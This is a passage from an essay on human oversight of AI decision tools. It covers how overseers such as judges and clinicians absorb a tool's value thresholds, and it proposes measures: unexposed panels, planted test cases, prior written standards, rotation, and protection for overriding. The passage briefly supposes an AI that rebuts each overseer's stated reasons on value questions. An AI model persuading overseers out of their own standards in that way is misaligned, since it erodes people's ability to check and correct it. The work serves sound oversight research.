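Using flags instead of recommendations also weakened good advice. A fair recommendation to call the police multiplied clinicians' odds of doing so by 2.74, while a fair flag multiplied them by only 1.57. Non-experts showed no significant response to fair or biased flags, so they avoided the bias by largely ignoring the AI.

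Clinicians may have done better, because they responded to the fair flags and not to the biased ones. That would show discernment, but the difference between the two responses is only borderline statistically significant. Adam and colleagues also point out that the biased AI suggested calling the police more often, so clinicians may have rejected its flags as excessive without noticing the bias.

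A flag still contains a value judgment, because someone decided how much risk of violence warrants one. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper, argues that purely descriptive tools leave more of the value judgment to the human but do not provide neutral information. In Green and Chen's loan experiment, showing people only a percentage seemed to make them less tolerant of risk. Removing the recommendation takes away a verdict to defer to and reduces the fear of contradicting one, but the overseer's threshold may still move.

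### Explanations and training that fail

Explanations often make a tool's advice more persuasive without helping overseers see when the tool has the wrong priorities. Mishra and colleagues found that a richer display increased agreement with the AI but barely changed discernment.

An explanation can undo the benefit of deciding first. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations of why the AI's choice was better than the person's. People who decided first and then saw such an explanation followed wrong advice about as often as people who saw ordinary explanations from the start. The researchers suspect that an explanation aimed at someone's own decision is especially persuasive. An AI that rebuts each overseer's stated reasons on a question of values could have the same effect.

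Training has also had mixed results. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) concludes that training overseers and showing them confidence scores seem to have inconsistent benefits. In the hiring experiments described earlier, the effects of an implicit association test and counterfactual explanations were too uncertain to recommend either. The evidence for the general warning in the tissue experiments is stronger, but it comes only from a factual task.

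### Panels that have never used the tool

To detect absorption, an organisation needs to compare people who use the tool with people who don't. A court could take a random sample of files, remove the tool's scores and recommendations, and give the files to a panel of judges from a similar court that has never had the tool. If the panel releases 80 of 100 borderline defendants and the court's own judges release 55, asking both groups for risk estimates would help show whether they differ in how they estimate risk or in how much risk they accept.

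Schroeder and colleagues needed a group that had not seen GPT-4's suggestions to detect their effect on people's labels. In their experiment, people working alone agreed with one another only to a low or medium degree, depending on the label, so a panel would need more than one unexposed person per file, which makes it expensive.

A panel's disagreement with overseers doesn't prove the overseers are wrong. They may have learned something useful from the tool, or their local cases may differ in ways the files don't record. Measuring both groups before the tool arrives would let researchers subtract any differences that already existed. Unexposed people will also be harder to find for some systems, such as chatbots, than for a particular bail tool, which many judges have never used.

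A panel that works separately from the overseer provides a measurement without adding another source of influence. Showing the overseer the panel's view alongside the tool's could reduce some errors but add others. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) found in *Does More Advice Help?* that always displaying a second opinion made people follow wrong AI advice less often but also reject right advice more often. Letting people choose when to ask for a peer's opinion avoided the increase in rejected right advice in some cases.

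### Planted cases with known value errors

Another way to measure an overseer's independence is to slip test cases into the normal workload. If the cases are meant to test values, their facts and risk estimates must be accurate, and only the recommendation should be wrong. Otherwise, an overseer could do well by spotting factual mistakes.

Suppose a legislature has set the threshold for detention at 60%. The test uses 100 invented defendants, 50 with a risk of 50% and 50 with a risk of 70%. Half the recommendations in each group follow the legislature's standard and half contradict it. The misaligned recommendations are therefore 25 to detain someone at 50% and 25 to release someone at 70%. Including both kinds prevents a judge from scoring well just by being lenient.

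An overseer who rejects 30 of the 50 misaligned outputs and 10 of the 50 sound ones has override rates of 60% and 20%. Discernment is the difference between these rates, 40 percentage points. The table compares this overseer with three simpler ones.

| Overseer | Misaligned outputs rejected | Sound outputs rejected | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overseer in the example | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 40 points |
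| Always applies the 60% threshold | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 100 points |
| Ratifies everything | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 points |
| Has absorbed a 40% threshold | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 0 points |

The last overseer would detain all 100 defendants, so they reject every recommendation to release, whether or not it is sound. Discernment alone would not distinguish this overseer from one who approves the recommendations they are given, but the two override rates do.

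The people who write the cases need a standard that did not come from the tool. If the tool's developer marked the cases using its 40% cut-off, a judge who had absorbed that cut-off would score 100 points, while one who applied the legislature's threshold would score zero. The test would reward the change it was meant to detect. The legislature or another accountable body should therefore set the standard, and people who have not used the tool should write the cases without asking it to draft them.

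Many value questions have no agreed threshold. Case writers could keep only the cases on which they independently reach the same answer, but this would probably make the test too easy, and it could miss the AI's influence on difficult cases. In *Who Goes First?*, seeing the AI's output from the start raised agreement with its flags from 64% to 73% for findings on which radiologists tend to disagree, but had almost no effect for other findings.

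The scores are also noisy. With 50 outputs of each kind, the margin of error on the 40-point result is about 18 points either way, so a fall to 30 points the following year could easily be due to chance. Halving the margin would take four times as many cases. An overseer with good discernment may also still reject many sound outputs. If 50 of 1,000 real recommendations were misaligned, the overseer in the example would catch 30 but also reject 190 sound ones, so somebody would have to review the rejections.

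Staff should know that the organisation uses planted cases, but not which ones. The organisation must also remove each planted case before anyone acts on it.

### Standards written in advance

A written standard gives overseers something besides their own memory to compare the tool with. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a comparison with benchmarks such as legal standards, professional norms or thresholds set beforehand. To keep overseers from absorbing the tool's values, the standard has to predate the tool and be specific enough to settle cases, as in "detain only above a 60% risk of misconduct".

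The tissue experiments showed that people do not always apply a rule, even when it is clear. Overseers may need to write down how the standard applies to a case before they see the output, which combines this remedy with deciding first.

A precise standard can also be unjust in unforeseen cases, so the organisation will sometimes need to revise it. If only people who use the tool take part, the tool could influence the revision. Keeping the old version, with the reasons for each change, would let outsiders see whether the standard was moving towards the tool's own standard.

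### Time away from the tool

Under rotation, overseers regularly spend periods deciding cases without the tool. This is meant to counter absorption by giving them practice at applying their own standards. It also lets researchers compare a judge's threshold during these periods with the same judge's threshold before the tool was introduced.

The evidence for rotation is indirect. It suggests that short breaks may not be enough, because some of the AI's influence persisted after people stopped using it, both in the tissue experiments and in the chatbot conversations about moral dilemmas. An overseer who returns to the AI before the effect has faded would start the next period already influenced.

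Rotation has greater drawbacks when the tool is better. If the tool estimates risk better than judges do, defendants whose cases fall in the periods without it may get worse decisions. Jain's raters improved considerably with practice, so moving experienced overseers to other work would also waste skill.

Putting overseers in touch with one another takes fewer resources, and the experts in the workshops run by Faas and colleagues wanted such contact. It would be better to pair an overseer who uses the tool with someone currently working without it than with another user, because colleagues who have all used the same tool may just confirm each other's new standard.

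### Protection for a reasoned override

Some overseers have an independent judgment but don't act on it because they fear blame. Agudo and colleagues observe that people tend to credit the algorithm when an automated system succeeds and blame the human when it fails. An organisation could counter this by promising to judge an override by the information and reasons available at the time, not by how the case turned out. The overseer would record the reasons when making the decision.

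If overseers need a written reason or a supervisor's approval only when they override the tool, agreeing with it is less work as well as safer. The organisation could ask them to briefly explain a random sample of all their decisions, including those that follow the tool.

The mock-jury studies described earlier did not settle whether overseers disagree with a tool more often when they are protected from blame. An organisation could test this by introducing the protection in some offices before others and giving planted cases to all of them. If the protection works as intended, overseers who have it should reject more of the misaligned outputs without rejecting many more of the sound ones. If both rejection rates rise equally, the protection has only made overseers more willing to disagree.
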